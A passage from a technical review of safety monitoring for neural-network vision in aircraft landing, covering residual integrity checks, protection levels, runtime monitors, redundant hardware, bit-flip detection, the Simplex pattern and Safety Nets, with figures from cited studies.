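The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of squares of independent, normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The number of terms is called the degrees of freedom. Eight coordinate errors would give eight degrees of freedom, but the fit adjusts six unknowns to make the residuals as small as possible and uses up six of them. For the remaining two, the probability that ordinary noise pushes s above a threshold t has a simple form:

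Pr(s > t) = e^(−t/2), so t = −2 ln(false-alarm rate)

A false alarm is a rejection caused by ordinary noise alone. For a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per image, the threshold is −2 ln(0.001), or about 13.8. If every standard deviation is 1 pixel, the check rejects the corners when the root-mean-square residual exceeds about 1.3 pixels.

If a landing system processes 30 independent images per second, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand means a false alarm about every 33 seconds, or five or six in a three-minute approach. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets more faults through. The last column of the table applies to a fault that, without noise, would produce residuals with a combined size of 5 standard deviations (s = 25).

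| False-alarm rate per image | Threshold for s | Average time between false alarms | Chance of missing the fault in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 3.3 seconds | 2% |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 33 seconds | 8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 23.0 | 56 minutes | 38% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 32.2 | 93 hours | 72% |

Successive images of one approach are not independent. Haze or vibration affects many frames in a row, so false alarms tend to come in runs with longer gaps between them. Missed faults also tend to come in runs, so a check that misses a fault in one frame may well miss it in the next.

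The algorithm printed in the paper reverses the last step. It calculates the chi-squared probability density at s and rejects the corners if the density is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest at s = 0, so this rule would discard the best fits and keep the worst. The paper's text describes the opposite, an alert when the sum exceeds the threshold. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, also rejects large residuals, so the printed algorithm is almost certainly a misprint.

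### The check on runway images

Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 images from LARD and validated them on 1,261 more, each cropped to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. For each runway corner, the network produces a coarse map of where the corner might be. A final layer called Soft Argmax turns the map into probabilities and averages the positions, weighted by those probabilities. This average can fall between the cells of the map, which allows errors smaller than a pixel. The table compares Soft Argmax with a conventional final layer that calculates the coordinates directly.

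| Network | Average error with Soft Argmax | Average error with a conventional layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.80 pixels | 1.46 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 0.65 pixels | 2.50 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 0.50 pixels | 10.59 pixels |

These are presumably pixels of the cropped image. When a runway was too large for the crop, the researchers halved the image until it fitted. One pixel of the crop therefore corresponds to several camera pixels when the aircraft is close to the ground.

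The researchers tested the integrity check with ResNet18. The network's predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest widening each by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the predicted one, s is on average 1.44 times as large as it should be. At a threshold of 13.8, this raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.8%, or one false alarm every four seconds.

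Standard deviations that are too large instead shrink s and hide faults. The paper recommends slightly overstating them to keep the check sensitive, but by its own formula this makes the check less sensitive. Overstated uncertainty is the safer error for a Kalman filter, because the filter then relies less on the camera.

The main test was based on a real failure in which the network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. No pose of the aircraft makes the known runway look like that, so even the best fit leaves large residuals. To produce many such cases, the researchers kept the network's outputs for the validation images, moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the reference data, and recalculated s. The values of s closely followed the theoretical chi-squared distribution before the change and were clearly separate from it afterwards.

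The test supports the principle but doesn't measure how well the check would work in flight. It covers one artificial error of one size, the paper gives no detection rate, and the network had almost certainly seen the test runways in training. Still, the result suggests that the residuals would reveal a database error of the same size in the position of one runway end, which the stated uncertainty cannot do.

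### Errors that match another pose

Whenever the aircraft moves or turns, the four corners move in the image in a particular pattern. There are six independent patterns, one for each unknown in the pose. If the network's errors happen to form one of these patterns, or a combination of them, they look exactly like a movement of the aircraft. The fit then returns the wrong pose and leaves no residual. To a first approximation, the residuals are

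r = (I − H H⁺) e

where all quantities are in units of standard deviations, e contains the eight coordinate errors, H contains the six patterns, H⁺ is its pseudo-inverse and I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets removes everything that a change of pose can explain. Even for purely random errors, the fit absorbs on average six eighths of the squared error, so only a quarter of it is visible to the check.

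Two parallel runways of the same size are the clearest example. If the network marks all four corners of the left runway when the aircraft is approaching the right one, the corners are sharp and perfectly match a runway with the expected dimensions. The stated uncertainty and s are both small, but the position is wrong by the distance between the runways. A corrupted weight that moves all four corners by the same amount is nearly as hard to detect, because the shift looks like a slight turn of the aircraft.

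Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check becomes weaker as the errors of the four corners become more correlated, and that a perfectly correlated error can be impossible to detect. Some correlation is likely, since one network finds all four corners in the same image.

Errors in only some of the corners can also escape detection. Bruvik and colleagues show that detecting them requires the correct corners alone to determine the pose. If one corner is wrong, the other three supply six coordinates, just enough for the six unknowns. If two are wrong, the other two supply only four, and a range of poses fits them exactly. The wrong corners then leave no residual if they lie where one of those poses would put them. The 184-metre error moved two corners and still produced large residuals, but some other errors in two corners would not.

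The same paper calculates how large a hidden error can be. It uses a quantity from satellite navigation called the protection level, a limit that the position error exceeds only with a stated small probability, even if the check has missed a fault. The navigation system compares the protection level with the largest error that is safe for the operation, and declares itself unavailable if the protection level is higher. For each direction, the formula is

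protection level = g × λ + k × σ(position)

The factor g is the position error, in metres, that the worst single-corner fault causes for each standard deviation of residual it leaves. λ is the residual size at which the chance of missing a fault has fallen to an acceptable value. The last term allows for ordinary noise. The simulations used a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, a permitted risk of 10⁻⁵ for an undetected excessive error, and an assumed probability of 10⁻⁴ that a corner is faulty. These settings give a λ of about 7.0 and a k of about 4.6.

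The simulation used a camera view of the four corners of a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel in each corner coordinate. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the protection level along the approach was more than 700 metres. The check therefore could not rule out, at the chosen level of risk, that the aircraft was several hundred metres closer to the runway than estimated. When the camera views the runway head-on, a movement along the approach and a change of pitch shift the corners in almost the same way, which makes g large in the direction of the approach.

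Even this figure depends on an untested assumption. Satellite operators can estimate how often a satellite fails from years of records, but no comparable fault rate exists for networks that locate runway corners, so Bruvik and colleagues chose the 10⁻⁴ themselves. They also assumed that corners fail independently, which is untrue when the network picks the wrong runway.

### Three kinds of monitor

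The limit on stated uncertainty and the residual check both test the network's output. Other monitors check the image or the conditions in which the camera took it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sorted these monitors into three kinds and tested one of each on runway detection. The group comes from French research institutes and the avionics manufacturer Thales.

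| Monitor | What it should reject | How it worked in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) monitor | Images taken outside the stated operating conditions | Compared the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted approach cone |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor | Images inside the ODD that are unlike the training data | Measured four properties of the image and compared them with the training images |
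| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor | Images on which this particular network fails | Compared values inside the network with those from correct detections |

The approach cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and a deviation of up to 4 degrees to either side. Roll and yaw may each reach 10 degrees, and the nose may pitch down by up to 8 degrees. Such an ODD monitor consists of simple rules that engineers can verify like conventional software. In an aircraft, however, it would need position and attitude from other sensors, such as satellite and inertial navigation. The ODD requires clear daylight, but the monitor in the test did not check the weather because the dataset does not record it.

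The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejected an image if any of the four was among the most extreme values in the training data, for instance the outermost 1%. Such a monitor can detect an unusually dark or grainy image, but not unfamiliar content, such as construction work beside the runway threshold, in an image with ordinary brightness and contrast.

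The model scope is the set of all images on which a network is right. It differs from the training distribution because a network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one. Nobody can map the model scope completely, since that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image, so an OMS monitor looks for signs of failure. The monitor in the test took values from the last layer before the detector's output, grouped those from correct detections in training, and drew a box around each group, bounded by the group's lowest and highest values. In operation, it rejected any detection whose values lay outside all the boxes.

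The three kinds of monitor correspond to three of the four failures that verification does not rule out: inputs outside the ODD, OOD inputs inside it, and errors on ordinary inputs. An OMS monitor may also catch the fourth, a corrupted computation, if the corruption makes the network's internal values or outputs unusual.

### How many errors the monitors caught

Dario and colleagues trained a small YOLO detector to draw a box around the runway. Of the 12,212 training images they took from LARD, they kept the 7,868 that lay inside their ODD. They then assigned whole runways to either training or validation. They tested the detector on 2,212 rendered images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or if the area shared by the drawn box and the true one was less than 70% of the area the two boxes cover together.

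The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The next table gives missed errors and false rejections as shares of all 2,212 images, so caught and missed errors add up to 20.2%, apart from rounding. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the detector's error rate on the images that the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Missed errors | False rejections | Wrong among accepted images |
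|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut missed errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of images, but falsely rejected 31.1%. The researchers conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they caught far more errors than any one alone. They also say availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

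The last column suggests a more basic weakness in the monitors, which did only slightly better than rejecting images at random. Together they rejected 40.8% of all images and caught errors on 9.7%, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. Outputs that passed all three monitors were still wrong 17.7% of the time. Most of the small improvement over random rejection came from the OMS monitor. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two increased false rejections by about 11 percentage points without making accepted outputs any more reliable.

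This comparison makes the ODD monitor look somewhat worse than it is. Many of its false rejections were images outside the ODD that the detector handled correctly. Designers want to reject such images anyway, because no evidence supports the network's output there. The dataset also contains many poses outside the cone, which an airliner on a normal approach would seldom leave, so the monitor would probably reject far fewer images in service.

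The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of the test images. If it cut off the lowest and highest 1% of values for each property, it would reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training set. The rate was probably higher because the 22 training runways did not cover the variety of ordinary runways. More varied training images would widen the accepted ranges and reduce the false rejections.

A detector that fails on a fifth of all images is far too inaccurate for an aircraft, and the results may not apply to a more accurate one. A more accurate network makes fewer errors for a monitor to find, but each false rejection does as much harm as before. If a network were wrong on one image in 10,000, a monitor with a false-rejection rate of 1% would discard about 100 correct outputs for every error it could catch.

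### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues also used software to simulate five disturbances in the 2,212 test images (excess brightness, defocus, fog, frosted glass and sensor noise), each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the change. The table shows some of the results for the OOD and OMS monitors together, again as shares of all images.

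| Disturbance | Detector wrong | Missed errors | False rejections | Right and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brightness | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 0% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 0.2% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 40.7% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 0.9% | 67.2% | 3.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 40.0% |
| Strong frosted blur | 40.7% | 10.1% | 46.0% | 13.3% |

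With strong brightness or any level of noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected practically every image. Rejecting them is safe, and acceptable if such conditions are rare, but it makes the function unavailable even where the detector still works. Under mild noise, for example, the detector was right on 68% of images, but the monitors rejected almost all of them.

Frosted blur produced the most missed errors. At medium strength, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of all images and on 40.8% of those that the monitors accepted, so rejecting images at random would have done slightly better. The blur smears the runway's outline but probably leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges. The monitors also did little to make accepted outputs more reliable in mild fog, which is a more likely danger than very thick fog because no pilot would attempt a visual landing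 in the latter.

The OMS monitor did poorly on corrupted images when used alone. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images and the OMS monitor missed errors on 76.9%. Its boxes describe the network's internal values on clean images, and noise can produce a wrong detection with similar values. A limit on stated uncertainty fails in the same way, because both checks depend on calculations that the corruption has already affected. The researchers therefore recommend filtering out unfamiliar images before the OMS monitor examines the rest.

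### Whether a monitor is as hard to build as the model

These results support an old objection to monitoring. A monitor that could determine for any image whether the network had found the runway would itself have to locate the runway. Engineers cannot write down what a runway or a wrong answer looks like. If they train a second network to check the first, they need separate evidence that it is reliable, and it may fail on the same images. Similarly, Dario and colleagues write that conventional safety monitors compare a system with a second source of observation, but that tasks such as vision have no simple alternative to a neural network.

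Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, especially if the monitor has information that the network lacks. A network that reads a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels turns about 150,000 numbers into the positions of a runway's four corners. The residual check receives only those eight coordinates and their standard deviations, and compares them with the runway's surveyed dimensions. It takes a few matrix operations. Engineers can state its requirements, trace each line of code to one of them and test it by established methods.

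More outside information makes the check considerably stronger. Bruvik and colleagues repeated their simulation with the aircraft's attitude supplied by another source, such as the inertial system. That leaves three unknowns for eight coordinates, so the residuals have five degrees of freedom instead of two, and the software can no longer mistake a change of pitch for a change of distance. At 2 kilometres, the protection level along the approach fell from more than 700 metres to less than 140, while the levels with supplied attitude were about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically. The calculation treats the supplied attitude as exact, so a real inertial system would bring a smaller gain.

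Using more points on the runway also helps. At 1 kilometre, with attitude still unknown, increasing the number of points from four to 20, spread along the runway edges, reduced the protection level along the approach from over 400 metres to about 32 metres. This gain is less certain because it assumes that the errors of all 20 points are independent, even though the points come from the same network and image. More points also don't help if the network has chosen the wrong runway, whereas a measured attitude does.

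Outside information helps only if it bears on the error being checked for. The ODD monitor of Dario and colleagues used the aircraft's true position and attitude, which the detector did not have. Yet the detector was wrong on only 22% of the images the monitor rejected, hardly more than the 20.2% among all images. Knowing that an aircraft is inside the approach cone does little to show whether a box fits the runway. The same position would be far more useful for checking the vision system's final result, because it would immediately reveal an approach to the wrong parallel runway, as long as satellite navigation is available. If satellite navigation is jammed, the inertial system can still distinguish the two runways until its error approaches the distance between them.

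## Joining redundancy and uncertainty estimates in one architecture

A landing system needs redundant computers, checks on the model's output, and rules for what to do when a check fails. The illustrative design below combines safeguards that engineers already use or have tested separately. No manufacturer sells it in this form.

### Building the system

The design starts with a self-checking pair of computers that run network A in integer arithmetic, so their outputs match bit for bit when both are healthy. The computers compare the position and standard deviation of each runway corner, because later checks use both.

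Both computers must receive identical image data, so an image corrupted on its way from the camera produces the same wrong output in both. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) reports the same limit in ordinary digital circuits, where duplicating registers cannot reveal faults in their inputs. The camera attaches a checksum to each image to expose corruption in transit.

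A second pair runs network B, which has a different architecture and was trained on different images. This pair uses another type of processor and its own camera. Each pair forms one channel.

Monitors then check each channel's output for departures from the operational design domain (ODD), unfamiliar images and corners that do not fit the known runway. Finally, the system compares each position with satellite and inertial navigation data that no filter has yet merged with the camera's estimate. A short conventional program, the selection logic, decides which position the autopilot receives. It runs on its own processor with its own power supply.

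| What the selection logic finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The two computers of a pair give different outputs | Shuts down that channel and reloads its weights |
| A channel delivers nothing new before the deadline | Treats the channel as failed |
| A monitor rejects one channel's output | Uses the other channel if it agrees with navigation |
| Both outputs pass and agree with each other and with navigation | Averages them, with more weight on the smaller standard deviation |
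| Both outputs pass but disagree with each other | Uses the one that agrees with navigation, or rejects both if navigation cannot decide |
| Both outputs agree with each other but not with navigation | Rejects both |
| No usable output remains | Starts the fallback |

The sixth rule is debatable because it reduces availability to protect integrity. Two networks that agree could both be right while someone feeds the satellite receiver false signals, and the rule would then discard good positions. But networks also share errors, so their agreement is not strong enough evidence to overrule an independent source.

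### Reading a disagreement

If the outputs of the two computers in a pair differ by even one bit, there is a hardware fault. The pair can then process the image again. If the outputs now match, the fault was probably transient. If they still differ, a stored weight is probably wrong or a part has failed, and reloading the weights shows which.

Two different networks almost never produce identical outputs, so the system has to judge whether the gap between them is larger than their stated uncertainties explain. If their errors are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. The gap in standard deviations is therefore

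z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose channel A places the aircraft 3.0 metres left of the centreline and channel B places it 4.5 metres left, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The gap is 1.5 metres and the standard deviation of the difference is √0.5, or about 0.71 metres, so z is about 2.1. Ordinary Gaussian noise produces a gap at least this large in 3.4% of comparisons. With 30 independent comparisons per second, this happens about once a second, so a gap of this size is no reason for an alarm. A limit of 5 standard deviations, or 3.5 metres here, would give a false alarm about every 16 hours.

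If the errors have a correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂. With ρ = 0.3, the same gap is 2.5 standard deviations. Ignoring the correlation therefore makes the comparison less sensitive. It also understates the standard deviation of the averaged position, giving 0.35 metres instead of 0.40.

Dividing the gap between channels by the stated uncertainty allows a channel that reports a very large standard deviation to pass the comparison with almost any value. If channel B reports a standard deviation of 20 metres, a gap of 30 metres is only 1.5 standard deviations. The selection logic therefore needs an upper limit on the standard deviation as well as a limit on z.

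A disagreement between two channels does not show which one is wrong. Suppose A gives 3 metres and B gives 9, again with standard deviations of 0.5 metres, while satellite navigation gives 3.5 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The satellite position is 0.4 combined standard deviations from A and 4.9 from B, so B is almost certainly wrong. Without satellite navigation, the system may have to reject both.

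### Five failures in the same system

The table shows how each safeguard responds to five failures.

| Failure | Comparison within the pair | Monitors | Comparison with the other network | Comparison with navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped weight bit in one computer | Catches it | Catch it if the corners no longer fit a runway | Catches a large error | Catches a large error |
| Fog outside the ODD | Misses it | Catch thick fog, often miss mild fog | Unreliable, because fog affects both cameras | Catches a large error |
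| Confident misreading of a clear image | Misses it | Catch it if the corners do not fit the known runway | Catches it if the other network is right | Catches a large error |
| Power loss in both channels | Stops working | Stop working | Stops working | Has nothing to compare |
| Wrong runway database entry | Misses it | Catch it if the entry changes the runway's shape | Misses it | Catches a large error |

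Error-correcting memory repairs most flipped bits in the network's weights. If an error remains, the channel's two outputs differ on the first image where it affects the result, and the channel shuts down before the autopilot receives the position. The other channel continues alone, and until the first has reloaded its weights, the system has no second network to compare against for model errors.

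Fog does not cause a hardware fault, so the redundant computers agree even if their output is wrong. The model's uncertainty estimate may also stay small, as it did in some frames of the Airbus team's fog approach at Charlotte. An ODD monitor can use the airport's visibility report, but the aircraft may meet a fog bank missing from the report. Image monitors often miss errors in mild fog, which leaves satellite navigation as the best remaining check.

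If a network mistakes a taxiway crossing for the far end of a clearly visible runway, a check against the known runway dimensions will usually catch the error. The check will not catch a network that has picked out a parallel runway of the same size. The system then depends on navigation or on the other network, which may make the same mistake.

A power loss can stop both channels if their supplies draw on the same electrical bus. Voting and uncertainty estimates don't help in that case, because there is no output to examine. The selection logic detects the missed deadline and starts the fallback, which needs a separate power source. Each position also needs a time stamp, or the autopilot might keep using the last one as if it were new.

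A wrong database entry causes the same error in both channels. If the entry misplaces one end of the runway, the corners detected in the image no longer fit the stored shape. If it shifts the whole runway by 100 metres along the approach, the shape is unchanged and only a comparison with the navigation position can reveal the error. At 3 kilometres, a one-pixel error in the runway's width changes the estimated distance by more than 100 metres, so the discrepancy looks like noise. At 1 kilometre, the discrepancy is 4 times the 25-metre standard deviation calculated earlier, but the aircraft is then only 14 seconds from the runway threshold.

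### When one safeguard corrupts the other

The uncertainty estimate comes from the same hardware as the position, so a fault can corrupt it too. Suppose a flipped bit changes a corner's standard deviation from 2 pixels to 0.2. A Kalman filter weights measurements by 1/σ², so it would give this corner 100 times as much weight as it should. Comparing only the positions from two redundant computers would miss this fault. In systems with only one computer, a lower limit on the standard deviation provides some protection.

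When a deep ensemble runs on five separate computers to provide both redundancy and an uncertainty estimate, its spread does not distinguish a hardware fault from a difficult image. In the earlier example, five networks placed a corner at 501, 503, 502, 499 and 505 pixels, with a combined standard deviation of 2.8. If a hardware fault shifts the fourth output to 489, the average moves from 502 to 500 and the standard deviation rises to 6, as it might for a difficult image. A monitor with a 3-pixel limit would then reject the corner, even though the four working networks alone have a combined standard deviation of 2.5.

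A hardware fault persists on one computer, whereas disagreement between models changes from image to image. The system can also tell them apart by rerunning the suspect network on another computer. If the output changes, the first computer is faulty, and if it stays the same, the networks disagree.

Both safeguards can miss late outputs. Some detectors take longer on cluttered images because they have more candidate boxes to sort. If both channels slow down on the same image, they still agree, and the stated uncertainty covers only the error at the moment the camera took the picture. At 70 metres per second, an uncorrected delay of 0.2 seconds adds 14 metres of position error along the approach.

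*Uncertainty Probing and Compensation in Safety-Critical Systems*, a seminar abstract, proposes an algorithm that searches for the inputs with the longest delays. Its early results cover only simple synthetic functions, so how often such delays occur in aircraft vision systems is still unknown. Designers can still limit the danger by capping the number of candidate boxes, setting a deadline for every output and using the time stamp to correct for the aircraft's movement since the exposure.

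### Whether uncertainty estimates can detect flipped bits

A corrupted weight changes the values inside a network, much as an unfamiliar image does. A monitor built to recognise unfamiliar images might therefore also detect hardware faults without a second computer.

Gavarini, Stucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, used an image classifier's outputs to detect faults in its 268,346 weights. A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, and the highest logit tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. The researchers treated a low maximum as a sign of a fault. To test this, they forced single bits of the weights to 0 or 1, using a random sample of 16,609 of about 17 million possible faults, and considered the detection performance satisfactory.

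Ahmed and Tahoori (2024), however, report in *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint* that catching every fault this way would require false alarms on 45 to 69% of healthy outputs on one dataset and 97 to 98% on another. They instead added a small second output layer to the network and trained it so that its largest value is close to 1 for every image. During operation, a value outside the usual range signals a fault. The layer increased the number of weights by at most 5.5% and added almost no computation, while Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes would need 20 times the computation.

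The researchers tested the method on four networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, with 100 simulated runs for each setting. When random flips affected 5% of the stored values, the method flagged nearly all outputs from most of the networks as faulty. Permanent faults were harder to detect. With 5% of values stuck, one network lost only 2 percentage points of accuracy, and the method flagged about 20% of its outputs. The researchers consider such faults largely harmless because accuracy hardly changed.

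These fault rates are far higher than particle strikes would produce. Flipping 5% of 25 million weights would take 1.25 million upsets, or about two million hours at the earlier estimate of 0.6 upsets per hour. The results therefore apply more to worn-out memory than to a single flipped bit. The method also raised false alarms on 7 to 12.5% of healthy outputs, or two to four per second at 30 images per second.

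*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) also studied single faults. It trained a small second network to recognise unusual combinations of logits. In one example, a flipped bit made a classifier read a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the logit for 6 is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest. Across five combinations of classifier and dataset, the second network detected single errors with an accuracy above 90%. That is promising for an additional check that needs little computation, but a 10% error rate is far too high for a monitor that judges every image. A runway-corner network has no class logits, and its closest equivalent is the fit between the four corners and the known runway.

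*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) uses a decision tree to identify the cause of an error from how activations are distributed in selected layers of the network. A flipped memory bit typically makes a few activations extremely large, while noise or blur in the image shifts many of them slightly. On a YOLO detector, 98.4% of the errors triggered an alarm and 96.1% of the alarms were correct. With only two measurements from two layers, these figures were 96.7% and 93.4%.

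This distinction would be useful in a landing system, because reloading the weights fixes a flipped bit but not a blurred image. However, the test makes detection look easier than it would be in flight. Only 1 to 3% of random bit flips changed the final result, so Geissler and colleagues added many flips in the three highest exponent bits, which cause the most obvious errors. Faulty runs also outnumbered normal ones by about two to one. Faults are rare in flight, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

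Single flipped bits may not be the usual result of a fault in a graphics processor. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million simulator hours of tests that simulated faults in the individual logic gates of such a chip. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns in corrupted outputs, so a monitor that detects single flips well may do worse on real faults.

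A simpler test is to give the network an input whose correct response is already known. *Few-Shot Testing* (2024) reports that a single test input detected bit flips with 100% coverage in most experiments, on networks stored in memristors, an experimental type of memory. A landing system could run such a test before each approach, but the test would miss a fault that occurs afterwards.

None of these experiments tested the predicted variances or ensemble spread that a landing system would use. For now, they justify such monitors as an addition to paired computers, not a replacement for them, because comparing copies detects any difference in their outputs, however small, and healthy copies cause no false alarms.

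### The Simplex pattern

When the checks reject an output, the system needs a fallback. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a supervisor that ignores uncertain predictions and starts a fallback, such as stopping a self-driving car at the roadside.

The Simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, combines a capable function that nobody can fully verify, a simpler verified function, and a verified rule for switching between them. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance. The pattern does not depend on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. The capable function has control while its actions are safe, and the rule must switch to the simpler function while that function can still prevent an accident. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared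 needs 40 metres to stop, so switching 30 metres from an obstacle is too late.

An earlier design, Perception Simplex, applied the pattern to obstacle detection. A conventional program analyses distance measurements from a lidar and brakes if the neural network has missed an obstacle. Its developers proved that it detects any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. Small obstacles are therefore certain to be detected only at short range, which limits how fast the car may drive. The design is cautious because it has no information about lanes and may stop for an obstacle beside the car's path.

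*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two functions exchange information. The verified function can report an obstacle to the neural planner, which can then try to find another path. If the new path is still unsafe, the car brakes. This exchange cannot weaken the guarantee as long as the safety check never accepts an unsafe action and braking is always a safe option.

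Passing information from the network to the verified function is riskier, because a learned output could mislead that function. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the output comes from a function independent of the one being protected. For instance, the verified obstacle detector may use the network's lane markings, but not the output of a processing step that also feeds the network's obstacle detection, because an error in that step could disable both detectors at once.

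The same rule would apply to a verified edge detector in vision-based landing. To save time, a designer might let it search only the box the first network draws around the runway. But if the network draws the box around a taxiway instead, the edge detector won't search the part of the image that contains the runway.

The researchers tested their design in simulated driving, running each system ten times in each scenario. They made the neural network miss a parked obstacle.

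| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Collided in every run | Finished every run |
| Perception Simplex | Never collided, never finished | Finished 10% of runs |
| Synergistic Simplex | Never collided, never finished | Finished 70% of runs |

Lane information made the system much more available without causing a collision. In a separate simulator, where the planner could respond to reported obstacles, the car finished 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The researchers never tested both directions of communication in the same system.

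The guarantee assumes that every sensor works, obstacles do not move and lane detection is correct. Lane and obstacle detection are also unlikely to be independent in practice, because both use the same camera and lidar data. A damaged sensor or a flipped bit in shared network layers could affect both.

### Safety Nets

Safety Nets correct a network's errors by listing them in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied the method to two simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft to turn, climb or descend. For each combination of positions and speeds, ACAS X looks up the best advice in a table. The original tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, while the latest version of one current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

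A neural network can store most of this information in far less space, but it gives the wrong advice for some entries. Developers build a Safety Net in three steps:

1. They train networks to reproduce the reference table.
2. They run the networks on every entry in the table.
3. They store each entry that a network gets wrong, together with the correct advice, in a smaller correction table.

During flight, the system first checks the correction table and uses the network only if the table has no entry. The networks for horizontal advice were right on 99.65% of entries, and the complete system took up 4.76 mebibytes. The networks for vertical advice were right on 97.77%, and the complete system took up 222.83 mebibytes, nearly all for corrections. Each answer took less than 0.05 milliseconds on a desktop processor.

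The combined system always agrees with the reference table at the points the table contains. Real flights also pass between these points, where the combined system uses the nearest point but the original system interpolates between neighbouring ones, so their advice may differ. Another research group proved agreement over continuous regions for an earlier Safety Net, but only for a reduced set of speeds and times.

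| | Safety Nets | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Advice for avoiding another aircraft | Obstacle detection in a road vehicle |
| Protection against network errors | A table of every known error | A verified detector that can brake |
| Guarantee | The reference advice at every table point | No collision with an obstacle that the network misses, within the verified limits |
| Main assumptions | Correct reference table, inputs and computation | Working sensors and brakes, static obstacles, correct lane detection |
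| Evidence | A check of all 38.6 million table points | 99 simulated runs, including comparison systems |

Safety Nets also need the hardware protection described earlier. The correction table lists the errors the network makes with its original weights. If a flipped bit changes a weight, the network may make errors that are not in the table.

Vision-based landing cannot use a Safety Net on its images because the number of possible 224-by-224-pixel colour images has more than 360,000 digits, and no reference table gives the correct runway corners for each one. The Simplex pattern is more suitable because it needs no list of errors, but it needs a safe action to switch to.

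### Rejection close to the ground

A car can usually brake to a stop, but an aircraft on approach has to keep flying or land. High above the ground, the autopilot can continue with the instrument landing system or satellite navigation if they work, the pilot can land by eye, or the aircraft can go around (break off the approach and climb away). Satellite navigation is not a fallback if the camera is being used because of jamming, and the pilot may not see the runway either if fog made the system reject the image.

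A go-around also needs height. On a 3-degree path at 70 metres per second, an aircraft descends at about 3.7 metres per second. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to respond and then pulls up at 0.1 g. It loses about 7 metres before the pull-up and another 7 during it, so an aircraft that begins a go-around below about 14 metres will probably touch the runway. Aircraft can go around after a touchdown, but doing so leaves less room for error.

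Whether to reject an output therefore depends on the danger of the alternative. Let p be the probability that an output is dangerously wrong once a monitor has rejected it, w the probability that using such an output causes an accident, and f the probability that the fallback causes one. Rejection is safer if

p × w > f

Suppose 1% of rejected outputs are dangerously wrong and half of those would cause an accident if used, so using a rejected output carries a 0.5% chance of an accident. If a go-around from 300 metres causes an accident once in 100,000 attempts, rejecting the output is safer. If losing guidance 5 metres above a foggy runway causes an accident in 1% of cases, using the output is safer. These figures are invented, but they show why a fixed rejection limit is unsuitable for the whole approach.

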